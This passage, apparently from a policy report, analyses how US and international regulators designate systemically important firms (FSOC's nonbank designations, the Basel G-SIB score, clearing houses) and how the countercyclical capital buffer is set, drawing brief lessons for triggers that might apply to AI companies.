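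Collyer's ruling on costs relied on Michigan v. EPA, which the Supreme Court decided in 2015, after the designation. The Environmental Protection Agency could regulate power plants if regulation was "appropriate and necessary", and the Court held that the agency could not call regulation appropriate while ignoring its cost, some $9.6 billion a year. The Dodd-Frank Act uses the same word in its list of factors, which ends with any other "risk-related factors" that the council deems appropriate. Collyer reasoned that cost was related to risk because billions of dollars in extra costs might weaken MetLife and make distress more likely, an argument the council had never answered.

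This looks like the weakest part of the opinion. The statute lets the council decide which additional factors are appropriate, and the link between cost and risk is indirect. No one could have calculated the cost in December 2014, because the Federal Reserve had not yet written the rules for insurers. The council argued that it should not have to consider cost until those rules existed. Collyer replied that a court can uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave at the time, and the council had said then that it did not need to consider cost at all.

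Jacob Lew, then Treasury Secretary, objected that the council's job is to deal with very unlikely events. He pointed out that the failures of AIG and Lehman Brothers would also have seemed highly unlikely before the crisis, as American Banker's *Damning Ruling Against FSOC Could Cripple Council* reported. According to JD Supra (2016), he also complained that the court had "imposed new requirements that Congress never enacted". His first point is a good reason to leave likelihood out of the test, but the council itself had included it. His second point is much stronger against the court's ruling on costs than against the rest of the opinion, which held the council to its own requirements.

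Collyer had not found MetLife harmless, so the council could have redesignated the company with a fuller explanation, as Cornelius Hurley, a law professor at Boston University, said at the time. The law firm Perkins Coie argued in a commentary that the council could admit and explain its departure from the guidance, and that this should take less time than an appeal. The government appealed instead, and the Trump administration dropped the case 21 months later, before the appeals court had ruled on the designation.

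### Three releases by vote

The council voted to remove the other companies from its list after they had changed to very different degrees. The table uses the council's figure for GE Capital's assets and Kress's figures for the rest.

| Company | Left the list | How | Change in total assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetLife | March 30, 2016 | Court order | Down almost 20%, after a spin-off |
| GE Capital | June 28, 2016 | Unanimous vote | Down 52% |
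| AIG | September 29, 2017 | Vote of 6 to 3 | Down about 10% |
| Prudential | October 16, 2018 | Unanimous vote | Up 17% |

GE Capital shrank from $549 billion in assets at the end of 2012 to $265 billion, according to the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2016). It disposed of about $272 billion of assets, including Synchrony, a consumer lender with $87 billion. Its commercial paper fell from $43 billion to $5 billion, and money market funds no longer held any of it. For every dollar of short-term funding, GE Capital had 58 cents in cash and other highly liquid assets in 2012 and $5.50 by the time the council removed it from the list. The council's main worry in 2013 had been that short-term lenders would suddenly withdraw, and GE Capital had largely removed that danger.

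In a statement quoted in Lofchie's *FSOC Rescinds "Systemically Important" Designation of GE Capital*, Lew presented the release as proof that designation was a "two-way process". On this view, the regime had worked because the council told a company why it was dangerous, the company became less dangerous, and the special supervision ended. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *De-Designation of GE Capital is a Milestone for FSOC* cautioned that other companies would find this precedent hard to follow, because GE Capital had essentially broken itself up.

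GE Capital's withdrawal from lending can also be seen as a harm to customers. In 2012 it was financing 243,000 commercial customers, 201,000 small businesses and 57 million consumers in the United States, and by 2016 it had stopped lending to American consumers and small businesses. MetLife made a similar argument about itself in its lawsuit, saying that designation would force it to raise prices and leave some markets, which would give customers less choice. The loss to GE Capital's borrowers was probably much smaller than the numbers suggest, because businesses such as Synchrony carried on under new owners, though some of the risk presumably moved with them.

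Designation may have been only one reason for the change at GE Capital. GE (2016) attributed the change mainly to a strategic decision to leave most of its financial businesses. It had given investors four reasons for the sales, including good market conditions and a poorer outlook for large finance companies that depend on borrowing in the markets, none of which mentioned designation. The Federal Reserve did not issue its order applying stricter standards to GE Capital until July 2015, three months after GE announced its plan. Still, GE Capital had begun meeting the council members' staff early that year to discuss how its plans would reduce the risk, so the prospect of release from designation must have had some influence.

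AIG's release was much more contentious. The council re-evaluated AIG in 2014 and 2015, kept the designation both times, and began another review in March 2016. AIG obtained two extensions and then announced, a week before the presidential election, that it would not contest the designation. In July 2017, under the new administration, AIG asked to be released. The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Notice and Explanation of the Basis* cites changes at AIG, such as lower debt, fewer derivatives and the sale of its aircraft leasing and mortgage insurance businesses. But customers could still cash in many of AIG's annuities and life insurance policies on demand, which had been one of the council's main concerns in 2013. The council had since studied how policyholders behaved in the past, and it no longer expected withdrawals to force AIG into disruptive asset sales.

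Martin Gruenberg, chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, dissented. In the members' statements published by the Financial Stability Oversight Council, he objected that the evidence came from much smaller insurers that had failed in moderately difficult times. His objection was fair, but nobody had better evidence, since no insurer of AIG's size had ever failed in a crisis without a government rescue. Janet Yellen, President Obama's appointee as Federal Reserve chair, voted for release, although in *Statement of Chair Janet L. Yellen* (2017) she called the original designation sensible. Dechert's *And Then There Was One* (2017) lists the council's independent insurance expert in the majority too.

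The outcome also depended on which members counted toward the two-thirds requirement. The head of the Securities and Exchange Commission had recused himself over a conflict of interest. Six members voted for release, which was two thirds of the remaining nine but only 60% of all ten. The statute requires two thirds of the members "then serving", and Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin ruled that a recused member was not serving for that decision. A simple majority upheld his ruling. Melvin Watt, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, maintained that release needed seven votes. He also objected that the council had never separately examined the statute's second ground for designation, which concerns a company's activities and does not depend on distress.

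Prudential, unlike AIG, had contested its designation in August 2016. Nine days after that year's presidential election, it asked the council to pause its review until a court ruled in MetLife's appeal, and a year later it asked the council to resume. The council voted unanimously to release Prudential, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Last SIFI Falls* (2018). Prudential had grown by then. Kress calculates from the council's data that the company's repurchase agreements, a form of short-term borrowing, had risen by 45% and its derivatives by 37%.

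Kress argues that the release was illegal. In 2012 the council had written that re-evaluations would focus on material changes at the company or in its markets since the last review. In his view, the council in 2018 merely disagreed with its own 2013 judgment about how many policyholders would withdraw their money. He also criticizes the council's evidence. One test used withdrawals from AIG in 2008, when a government rescue had reassured customers. Another used insurers that failed in the early 1990s, which were small, and a third used a rating agency's model whose assumptions the council could not fully check.

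His criticism of the evidence is persuasive, and the council conceded some of the weaknesses. His legal argument is less certain. The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Notice and Explanation of the Basis* (2018) reports some improvements, including lower leverage and more liquid assets. A promise to "focus" on changes also doesn't clearly forbid the council to correct a mistake, since the statutory test is whether a company still meets the standards. The argument was unlikely to reach a court anyway, because Dodd-Frank gives the right to sue to the designated company, and Prudential had no reason to challenge its own release.

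### Why the list is empty

The council's poor reasoning directly explains only MetLife's exit. It could have undone the other designations too, because the council had reasoned about all four companies in much the same way. The council could have repaired its reasoning, since it had the staff and data to estimate MetLife's losses and could have explained why likelihood should not matter, but it chose to defend the old decision.

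The court's demands explain even less. Collyer mostly asked the council to follow its own guidance or openly change it, and her ruling does not bind other judges. The council abandoned cost-benefit analysis in 2023, which suggests it did not regard her view of costs as final. The ruling may still deter the council, and the Congressional Research Service thinks it may make future designations harder to impose and defend.

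A change of government best explains Prudential's release and the end of the MetLife appeal. Kress concludes that Prudential simply waited for officials who disliked designation, although the company had contested its designation before the election. The change may explain AIG's release only in part, since Yellen and the insurance expert might have voted for it under any president. GE Capital left the list and MetLife won in court while Obama was still in office.

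The Biden administration wanted to make designation easier, but it put no company back on the list. The procedure was probably a large part of the reason, because it lets a government that opposes designation empty the list much faster than its successor can refill it. GE Capital, AIG and Prudential each left within about three months of formally asking for release, whereas MetLife's designation took 17 months from the first notice. The Biden council also spent almost three of its four years replacing the 2019 guidance.

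The Congressional Research Service adds that four companies may have been too few for the regime to survive politically. Each could credibly complain that the council had singled it out while leaving its competitors off the list. Three of the four were insurers, so their industry could portray the regime as an attempt to bring insurance under federal control. A longer and more varied list would have weakened both complaints, but the council was too slow to build one.

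### Lessons for a discretionary trigger

Congress did not specify whether officials must estimate how likely the danger is or weigh the costs of acting, and these two questions decided much of MetLife's case. The council has changed its answers repeatedly since. A legislature that creates a discretionary trigger should answer both questions in the statute. It should also have the main obligations written before the first designation, so that officials can estimate what those obligations will cost.

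Published criteria tell companies what to expect, but they also give companies grounds to sue when officials depart from them. The criteria should still be specific. Keith Noreika, the acting Comptroller of the Currency, who voted to release AIG, complained that weak criteria and a lack of transparency already made the process arbitrary. Officials should publish only criteria they intend to apply, and should explain in each decision where they depart from them and why. A candid page on vulnerability might have helped the council more than much of the 300 pages it wrote.

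The evidence has to connect the indicator to the harm. If an agency designated an AI company because AI systems did 80% of its research, it would still have to explain what could go wrong at that level, how the harm would spread beyond the company and roughly how bad it would be. The 80% figure alone would not show this, just as the sum of MetLife's exposures did not. Past data on an unprecedented danger may be missing or misleading, as the dispute over policyholders showed, so the law could expressly allow officials to rely on scenarios and wide ranges if they state their assumptions.

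A deferential standard of review protects officials' judgement, but a court can still overturn a decision they explained poorly. Officials also get less deference on questions of law than they did in 2016. The council had asked Collyer to defer to its reading of the statute under the Chevron doctrine, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. Dodd-Frank allowed Collyer only to dismiss the suit or order the council to rescind the designation. A law could also let the judge send a badly explained decision back for, say, 90 days while the obligations stay in force. The agency could then supply a missing estimate without starting again, and the company would not have to wait years for a final answer.

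Decisions to release a company need the same scrutiny. The council published long explanations for releasing AIG and Prudential but blacked out many of the figures that would show whether the companies' customers could cause a run. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether release was justified. A law could require an independent reviewer with access to the confidential data to publish an opinion before each release, and give someone other than the company the right to challenge the release.

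## How global banks and clearing houses are put on lists that have lasted

The US Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) has had no nonbank companies on its list since 2018, but two other lists from the same period are still in use. One covers global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), of which there are currently 29. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, identified the first group in November 2011, according to its *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025). The other list covers eight US clearing and payment systems that FSOC designated in 2012.

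### From market shares to a score

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, designed the method behind the first list. Its *Global systemically important banks* groups 13 indicators into five equally weighted categories: size, cross-border activity, interconnectedness, substitutability (how hard it would be to replace the bank's services) and complexity. For each indicator, the committee divides a bank's figure by the total for a sample of banks, mainly the 75 largest in the world, and multiplies by 10,000. This gives the bank's share in basis points, or hundredths of a percent, so a bank with 3% of the total gets 300.

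The table applies the method to an invented bank, Aldmoor. The sample totals are real figures for the end of 2024 from the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*.

| Category | Indicator | Sample total (€ billion) | Aldmoor (€ billion) | Indicator score | Category score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 112,282 | 2,246 | 200 | 200 |
| Cross-border activity | Foreign claims | 26,525 | 796 | 300 | 280 |
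| | Foreign liabilities | 21,778 | 566 | 260 | |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial firms | 11,305 | 226 | 200 | 200 |
| | Debts to other financial firms | 11,117 | 267 | 240 | |
| | Securities the bank has issued | 20,204 | 323 | 160 | |
| Substitutability | Assets held in custody for clients | 227,864 | 2,279 | 100 | 200 |
| | Payments | 3,448,906 | 68,978 | 200 | |
| | Underwriting of shares and bonds | 9,105 | 273 | 300 | |
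| | Trading volume | 493,546 | 14,806 | 300 | |
| Complexity | Face value of privately negotiated derivatives | 715,872 | 21,476 | 300 | 250 |
| | Assets without observable market prices | 756 | 15.1 | 200 | |
| | Securities held for trading or sale | 4,445 | 111 | 250 | |

Most category scores are simple averages. In the substitutability category, custody and payments count twice as much as underwriting and trading, so Aldmoor scores (2 × 100 + 2 × 200 + 300 + 300)/6 = 200. Its overall score is the average of the five categories, (200 + 280 + 200 + 200 + 250)/5 = 226.

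The committee also caps the substitutability score at 500, because the category had affected banks that dominate custody, payments or underwriting more than the committee intended. For a specialist that scores 1,500 in the category, the cap reduces the category's contribution to its overall score from 300 points to 100, which would not put it on the list by itself.

A bank that scores 130 or more goes on the list, and its score determines its "bucket". Each bucket carries a surcharge, which is extra common equity (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first) that the bank must hold. The surcharge is set as a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, which are its assets counted according to their riskiness. The banks in the next table come from the list of November 25, 2026, as reported in 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026).

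| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 banks, including Deutsche Bank, Mitsubishi UFJ (MUFG), Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo |

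Aldmoor is in bucket 1. If it has €800 billion of risk-weighted assets, its surcharge is €8 billion. If its share of derivatives rose from 3% to 3.6%, it would gain the four points needed to move it to bucket 2, and its surcharge would rise to €12 billion.

Because the score is built from shares, it also depends on what other banks do. The sample's total exposures grew from €66 trillion at the end of 2013 to €112 trillion at the end of 2024, so a bank could have grown by 69% without any change in its size score. Because the method only ranks banks against each other, it can't show that banking as a whole has become more dangerous.

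The Basel score also measures only how much damage a bank's failure would do, and the published standard makes this explicit. FSOC's failure to follow its own guidance on the likelihood of distress helped MetLife win in court, and a bank could not make the same argument against the Basel score. The drawback is that the score does not show how likely a bank is to fail. Credit Suisse was on the list when UBS took it over in an emergency rescue in March 2023. The Congressional Research Service notes that three of the four largest bank failures in US history came that same spring; none of those three banks was in the Basel sample.

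### When officials can override the score

After the Basel Committee calculates the scores, a bank's home supervisor or a foreign one can propose a change, including adding a bank that scores below 130. The committee reserves this for "exceptional cases" and expects them to be rare. The proposal must significantly change the bank's treatment, for example by moving it to another bucket. The supervisor must document the evidence, which can include things the indicators miss, such as a major restructuring. It may not argue that the bank is unusually safe or that its country is well prepared to wind it up. The committee makes a recommendation, and the FSB and national authorities make the final decision.

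A home supervisor needs a stronger case to lower its own bank's surcharge than to raise it, while a foreign supervisor needs a stronger case to raise that surcharge than to lower it. The committee justifies this difference by saying that its standards are minimums. The rule also makes it harder for governments to protect their own banks or burden foreign competitors.

Politics has still influenced the lists through the indicators. *EU carve-out halves BNP Paribas' cross-border G-Sib activity* (Mok, 2026) describes special treatment for exposures within the European banking union, whose member countries share a bank supervisor. The Basel Committee agreed in May 2026 to consult on whether to embed this treatment in its framework. One argument for it is that a common supervisor should make a cross-border failure easier to manage. But banks elsewhere can reasonably object that a formula with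 a regional exception no longer treats all banks alike.

### Moving between buckets

The committee repeats the calculation every year, so a bank can move down without asking for a review. The 2026 list has the same 29 banks as the 2025 list, but two of them changed bucket. BNP Paribas rose from bucket 2 to bucket 3, which raises its surcharge to 2%, and MUFG fell from bucket 2 to bucket 1, which lowers its surcharge to 1% (Walker 2026, *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief*). The FSB attributed the moves mainly to changes in the size and structure of the banks' business, and the complexity indicators had the largest effect on scores. ICBC had moved up to bucket 3 a year earlier.

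A higher surcharge takes effect about two years after the date of the data behind it. BNP Paribas (2026) announced that its new classification is based on data from December 31, 2025, and that the 2% requirement starts on January 1, 2028. Its minimum leverage ratio, which does not depend on how risky its assets are, would also rise that day from 3.85% to 4.10% if the bank keeps the same classification in 2027 and its supervisor changes nothing else. The two-year delay is tolerable for large banks because their market shares usually change slowly, and it gives them time to raise capital or shrink. Some banks have trimmed their balance sheets at the end of the year to lower their scores, and the Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments against this "window dressing" in October.

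National authorities can demand more than the Basel minimum. *On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks* (2026) describes how such differences have fed complaints about an uneven playing field. Six US banks face higher surcharges at home than under Basel's method, and Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, says Federal Reserve reforms could narrow the gap. One of the Federal Reserve's two scoring methods uses fixed coefficients instead of shares, so a bank's score can rise just because the economy has grown. The Federal Reserve's proposal of March 2026, published in the Federal Register, would update that method every year for inflation and economic growth. Basel's method uses shares, so a bank can grow without its score rising if other banks grow as fast.

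### The eight clearing and payment systems

A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade. If a buyer defaults, the clearing house still pays the seller, using money it has collected from its members. This protects traders from each other's defaults, but if the clearing house itself failed, it could harm all of them at once. Clearing houses and similar systems for payments and securities are "financial market utilities" under the Dodd-Frank Act. FSOC can designate one if its failure or disruption could spread serious credit or liquidity problems among financial institutions and thereby threaten the financial system.

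The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) designated eight financial market utilities in July 2012. The Federal Reserve is the main regulator of two: the Clearing House Payments Company, which runs a large payment system, and CLS Bank, which settles currency trades. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and ICE Clear Credit, which clear derivatives. The Securities and Exchange Commission regulates the other four: the Depository Trust Company, which holds securities, and the Fixed Income Clearing Corporation, the National Securities Clearing Corporation and the Options Clearing Corporation. The list had not changed in 13 years when the Congressional Research Service reviewed it in November 2025.

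FSOC considers the value of a system's transactions, its exposures, its links to other systems, the likely effect of its failure and any other factor it thinks appropriate. The notice, hearing and two-thirds vote work much as they do for nonbank companies, but the consequences are quite different, as the table shows.

| | Nonbank companies | Clearing and payment systems | Global banks |
|---|---|---|---|
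| On the list | 0 (formerly 4) | 8 | 29 |
| Selection | Vote on each company | Vote on each system | Formula, with rare overrides |
| Main consequence | Bank-style standards | Stricter risk management and examinations | Surcharge of 1% to 3.5% |
| Main regulator | The Federal Reserve, added by designation | Same as before | Same as before |
| Benefit written into the regime | None | Access to Federal Reserve accounts and loans | None |
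| Regular review | Yearly | Not required | Yearly |

### Why these lists survived

The clearing and payment systems are the best comparison with the nonbank companies, because the same council chose both under the same law and by the same majority. The list of eight systems has lasted even though the council had no scoring formula for them and designation was all-or-nothing, so a list can evidently last without a formula or graded consequences.

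The Congressional Research Service attributes the lack of controversy to the rules themselves. They concerned risk management, which the systems' regulators already supervised, and left those regulators in charge. The Federal Reserve can overrule the other two agencies in an emergency but has never done so. Designating an insurer, by contrast, gave a bank regulator authority over a business that Congress had left to the states. Dinwoodie (2024), a former Treasury and SEC official, made a similar objection about asset managers in *Written Statement of Jeffrey T. Dinwoodie*, arguing that the Federal Reserve has no demonstrable expertise in their industry. He wanted nonbank designation to remain a last resort and described the power over clearing and payment systems as "commonly overlooked".

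Benefits probably helped too. A designated clearing house can, with the Federal Reserve's consent, keep cash in an account there and earn interest on it, which is safer than keeping it at a commercial bank. It may also be able to borrow from the Federal Reserve in an emergency. The nonbank companies got no such rights. Dinwoodie notes that investors might take designation as an implicit government guarantee, which could give a company an advantage over its rivals. MetLife sued despite that possible advantage.

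A less flattering explanation is that the eight systems have few ways off the list. FSOC does not have to review them regularly, and the Congressional Research Service reads the law as not letting them appeal to a court. But FSOC can release a system whenever two thirds of its members agree. In 2017 and 2018 it released AIG and Prudential but kept all eight systems, which suggests that its members did not strongly object to designating the systems. There was opposition in the House, which passed a bill in the 2017–18 Congress (H.R. 10) that would have abolished both designation powers.

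For the global banks, the formula and the graded surcharges probably mattered more. Every bank that scores 130 or more is on the list unless officials make an exception, so a bank can't easily complain that officials singled it out and spared an equally important rival. A bank can also check the arithmetic, because the committee publishes the sample totals and thresholds. This works because banks are similar enough to compare. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also regulate nonbanks automatically above a simple threshold, such as asset size, but warns that size means different things in different industries. An insurer with $500 billion in assets may be much less prone to a run than a lender of the same size that borrows for a few weeks at a time.

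Graded surcharges make each decision less consequential. Aldmoor would need €4 billion less capital if it moved from bucket 2 to bucket 1, whereas a nonbank company that won its case escaped the whole regime. Governments can also adjust the surcharges without abolishing them, so the current US dispute is about their size. But getting onto the list is still all-or-nothing. A bank with Aldmoor's risk-weighted assets would face no surcharge at 129 points but one of €8 billion at 130, when it would also have to meet separate requirements for debt and capital that can absorb losses if it fails.

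Of the four explanations, only the presence of an existing supervisor applies to both surviving lists and not to the empty one. Three lists are too few to prove that this made the difference, especially since banks were already used to capital requirements when the surcharges were introduced. Still, a formula with graded surcharges would probably not have saved the nonbank list by itself. It might have answered the insurers' complaint about being singled out, but they would still have objected to a bank regulator writing their capital rules.

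## The countercyclical capital buffer: a formula that guides but does not decide

The countercyclical capital buffer depends on how much credit has grown in a whole country and applies to every bank that lends there, whereas the surcharge on a global bank depends on that bank's own size and connections. Among the financial regimes, the buffer comes closest to a trigger based on the speed of an entire field.

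A bank's capital is funding that it does not have to repay, mainly money from shareholders and profits it has kept. Losses reduce capital first, so depositors and other creditors lose nothing until it runs out. Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and €10 billion of capital, and regulators require 10%. If it loses €2 billion in a recession, the remaining €8 billion supports only €80 billion of risk-weighted assets, so the bank has to raise new capital during the recession or shrink by a fifth, mostly by lending less. When many banks cut lending at once, sound companies can't borrow, some of them fail, and the banks lose more. If the authorities could lower the requirement to 8%, the bank could keep all its loans.

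Banks have to build the releasable 2% before the recession. A boom is a good time to do this, because they have profits to retain and because many of the loans that later go bad are made then. According to the Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010), the buffer's main aim is to keep credit flowing when the financial system comes under stress after a period of excessive lending. A higher requirement may also slow the boom by making credit more expensive, but the committee treats this as a side benefit.

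### From credit to a reference rate

The first of the calculation's three steps is to divide credit by GDP. Credit means all the debt of households and non-financial companies, whether they borrowed from banks, other lenders, bondholders or foreigners. This broad definition predicted banking crises considerably better than a narrow one, and it stops banks from lowering the figure by passing their lending to other firms. The definition leaves out government debt because that tends to fall in good times, so including it would mask a boom.

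The second step is to estimate a long-run trend for this ratio, because credit normally grows faster than GDP as a financial system develops. The gap is the ratio minus the trend. The committee uses the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard tool in macroeconomics, which chooses the trend values *T* for a series of ratios *R* that minimise

Σ(*R*ₜ − *T*ₜ)² + λ Σ[(*T*ₜ₊₁ − *T*ₜ) − (*T*ₜ − *T*ₜ₋₁)]².

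The first sum grows when the trend moves away from the data, and the second grows when the trend bends. The smoothing parameter λ sets the weight on the second sum. Economists normally use 1,600 for business cycles in quarterly data. The committee chose 400,000, which makes the trend much smoother, because credit cycles last longer. Under a common rule, λ rises with the fourth power of the cycle's length, so a cycle four times as long needs 1,600 × 4⁴, or about 410,000.

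The committee uses a one-sided filter, which calculates the trend for each quarter from only the data up to that quarter. An ordinary trend for 2006 would also draw on data from 2007 and later, which nobody had in 2006. An authority reruns the filter every quarter and keeps the latest value.

The third step converts the gap into a buffer, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. The guide rate is zero up to a gap of 2 percentage points and 2.5% from a gap of 10 points. In between it rises in a straight line:

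guide rate = 2.5% × (gap − 2)/8.

A gap of 6 points gives 2.5% × 4/8 = 1.25%. Aldmoor, the invented global bank with €800 billion of risk-weighted assets, would need €10 billion of extra capital if all its lending were in that country. (The Capability Surge Index, a proposal for AI, borrows this design.)

The committee published its British data, and the last column of the table applies the formula to them.

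| Quarter | Credit (£ billion) | GDP (£ billion) | Ratio (%) | Trend (%) | Gap (points) | Guide rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 Q2 | 1,437 | 1,172 | 122.7 | 121.8 | 0.9 | 0% |
| 2004 Q3 | 1,488 | 1,187 | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| 2005 Q3 | 1,622 | 1,243 | 130.5 | 126.1 | 4.4 | 0.75% |
| 2006 Q1 | 1,708 | 1,271 | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.31% |
| 2006 Q3 | 1,838 | 1,306 | 140.7 | 130.7 | 10.0 | 2.5% |
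| 2007 Q3 (crisis begins) | 2,078 | 1,382 | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.5% |
| 2009 Q1 | 2,459 | 1,436 | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5% |

The guide rate would have become positive three years before the crisis and reached its maximum one year before. If banks had been given a year to comply, the full 2.5% would have come into force just as the crisis began. The timing is impressive, but the buffer would have been too small. Bank of England analysis reported in the Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) suggests that British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5% to 5% in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending.

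The formula would not have helped an authority decide when to release the buffer. The gap kept widening for a year and a half after the crisis began, so an authority that followed the formula would have held the rate at 2.5% while banks were running out of capital. Falling GDP explains part of the widening. In the first quarter of 2009, the credit-to-GDP ratio rose by 6.8 points, of which about 1.7 came from the fall in GDP and the rest from credit, which was still growing.

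### Why the committee chose the gap

Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the committee, had tested the gap against other indicators. Property and share prices rose above their trends before crises but tended to fall back well before banks got into trouble, so a formula based on them would have released the buffer too early. Bank profits were a good warning sign in Britain and the United States before 2007 but a poor one in most other cases. In the early 1990s, American banks' total profits rose even as their loan write-offs surged. Low loan losses did not distinguish a moderately good year from a dangerous boom. Credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, worked well before 2007 but would have made the period around the 2001 recession look worse than the American banking troubles of the late 1980s and early 1990s.

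The committee also tested the gap against 24 past banking crises. In 19 of them, the gap averaged more than 2 points in the year before the crisis, which would have produced a positive guide rate. The average was 11.5 points in the United States before 2007 and 53 points in Ireland before 2008. The five exceptions were South Africa in 1989, France in 1994, Switzerland and Germany in 2007, and Japan in 2008.

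Germany's gap before the crisis was minus 11. The committee attributes the German, Swiss and Japanese crises to banks' international exposures, which a measure of domestic borrowing can't detect. The buffer partly addresses this because each bank's rate is an average of the rates in its private borrowers' countries, weighted by its exposures. If Aldmoor has half its exposures in a country with a 2% rate, 30% in one with a 1% rate and the rest in countries with no buffer, its own rate is 1.3%. Under this rule, a German bank lending to Americans would have held capital against the American boom if the American authorities had set a buffer rate in response to it.

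Japan's 1992 crisis narrowly counts as a success in this tally. The gap averaged about 12 points three years before the crisis and 2.5 points in the final year before it. The guide rate would have fallen from its maximum to about 0.15%, so a purely automatic buffer would have almost disappeared before the crisis began.

These results probably overstate how well the gap predicts crises. The committee chose the thresholds of 2 and 10 partly so that the guide rate would start rising two to three years before major crises and peak before they began, and it later counted those same crises as successful predictions. The thresholds also don't adjust for the size of a country's financial system. A gap of 10 points is 20% above trend where the trend is 50% of GDP, but only 5% above where the trend is 200%. The committee noted this problem but kept common thresholds because it found that no single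 pair worked much better in some countries than in others.

### What officials may do with the number

The guide rate has no legal force of its own. Each country's authority has to calculate it, publish it regularly and take it into account, but the rate "does not need to play a dominant role". Under this system of guided discretion, the authority can add other indicators, build its own version of the gap, and set a higher or lower rate than the formula gives, as long as it explains the decision publicly. In the MetLife case, the court faulted the US council for departing from its guidance while insisting that it had not. The Basel rules provide for departures and require a reason for them.

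The Basel Committee describes cases in which following the guide rate would be a mistake. If the credit-to-GDP ratio rises only because GDP has fallen, the authority may need to disregard the increase. It should form its own view of how much credit the economy can sustain, because the statistical trend is bad at capturing turning points. It should also check the gap against property prices, credit spreads, surveys of lending conditions and data on borrowers' ability to pay their debts. If the excess is confined to one sector, such as home loans, limits on those loans may be a better tool. The buffer is not meant to manage the business cycle or asset prices.

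An authority announces an increase in the buffer up to 12 months ahead, so that banks can meet it by retaining profits instead of cutting lending, while a reduction takes effect immediately. The committee advises reviewing the rate at least quarterly, since after a late decision and a year's notice, the increase could take effect after the boom has ended. When the authority releases the buffer suddenly, it should indicate how long the release will last, because a bank that expects the requirement to return in six months has little reason to lend out the capital.

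Countries have to apply each other's buffer rates up to 2.5%. If Sweden raises its rate, a Danish bank has to hold the Swedish buffer against its Swedish loans, and the Danish authorities may require a higher rate but not a lower one. This deals with much of the competition problem that troubled the US nonbank regime. Nonbank lenders are still not subject to the buffer, although their loans count towards the gap.

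Under the standards, each country chooses its own decision-maker. The Basel Committee finds that countries have given the role to central banks, supervisors, finance ministries and joint committees. Britain gave it to the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. The Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) describes the committee's objectives as contributing to financial stability and, subject to that, supporting the government's economic policy.

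### Who raised the buffer, and who released it

Most countries had no buffer to release when the pandemic arrived. At the start of 2020 the buffer rate was positive in Sweden, Norway, Iceland, Denmark, Britain, Ireland, the Czech Republic, Hong Kong and a few other places, but it was zero in the United States and most of the euro area. The table shows what the authorities in four of these places did.

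| Country | Before the pandemic | Lowest rate in 2020 | Later rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 2.5% | 0% | 2% from June 2023 |
| United Kingdom | 1%, due to reach 2% in December 2020 | 0% | 2% from July 2023 |
| Ireland | 1% | 0% | 1.5% from June 2024 |
| Czech Republic | Above 1% | 0.5% | Rebuilding began in 2021 |

Britain and Sweden cut their buffer rates straight to zero in March 2020. The Czech National Bank cut its rate to 1% in March and 0.5% in June because it thought banks had enough spare capital to absorb the expected losses, and it wanted to keep some of the buffer to release later. The Bank of England told banks it expected to hold the rate at zero for at least 12 months and would give the usual year's notice of any increase after that, which in effect gave banks two years to use the capital.

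Britain had released a buffer once before, in July 2016, just after the referendum on EU membership. The Bank of England had announced a rate of 0.5% only that spring, and banks did not yet have to meet it, so the release cancelled a future requirement. The Bank reinstated the 0.5% rate in June 2017 and raised it to 1% that November. The formula tracks only credit booms, and neither the referendum result nor the pandemic was the end of one.

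The effect of the releases on lending is harder to establish. Sweden's supervisor adopted a permanent buffer in 2021 partly because it thought its release had a positive effect. But governments were guaranteeing loans and central banks were buying bonds in the same weeks, so comparing lending before and after March 2020 can't isolate the buffer's effect.

*Caution: Do Not Cross!* (Couaillier, Lo Duca and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence by using loan records to compare euro-area banks lending in the same conditions. Banks whose capital was only slightly above their required buffers lent less during the pandemic than banks with more room, even after allowing for government support. Some of their borrowers cut jobs because they could not switch to another bank. These banks were allowed to use their buffers, but doing so limits dividends and bonuses and may alarm investors. This supports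 the idea that officially releasing a buffer is more useful than letting banks use one that formally remains in place, though the study does not measure how much lending a release produces.

The US rate has never been above zero. The Federal Reserve adopted its framework in 2016 and said it would activate the buffer when vulnerabilities were "meaningfully above normal". In March 2019 its board voted to stay at zero over the dissent of one governor, Lael Brainard, and a year later it had no countercyclical buffer to release. Following the formula would not have changed this, because the US credit-to-GDP gap was negative for most of the decade. Any positive rate would return to zero after 12 months unless the board renewed it. Nonbank designation, by contrast, continues until the council votes to end it.

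### Critics of the gap and its defenders

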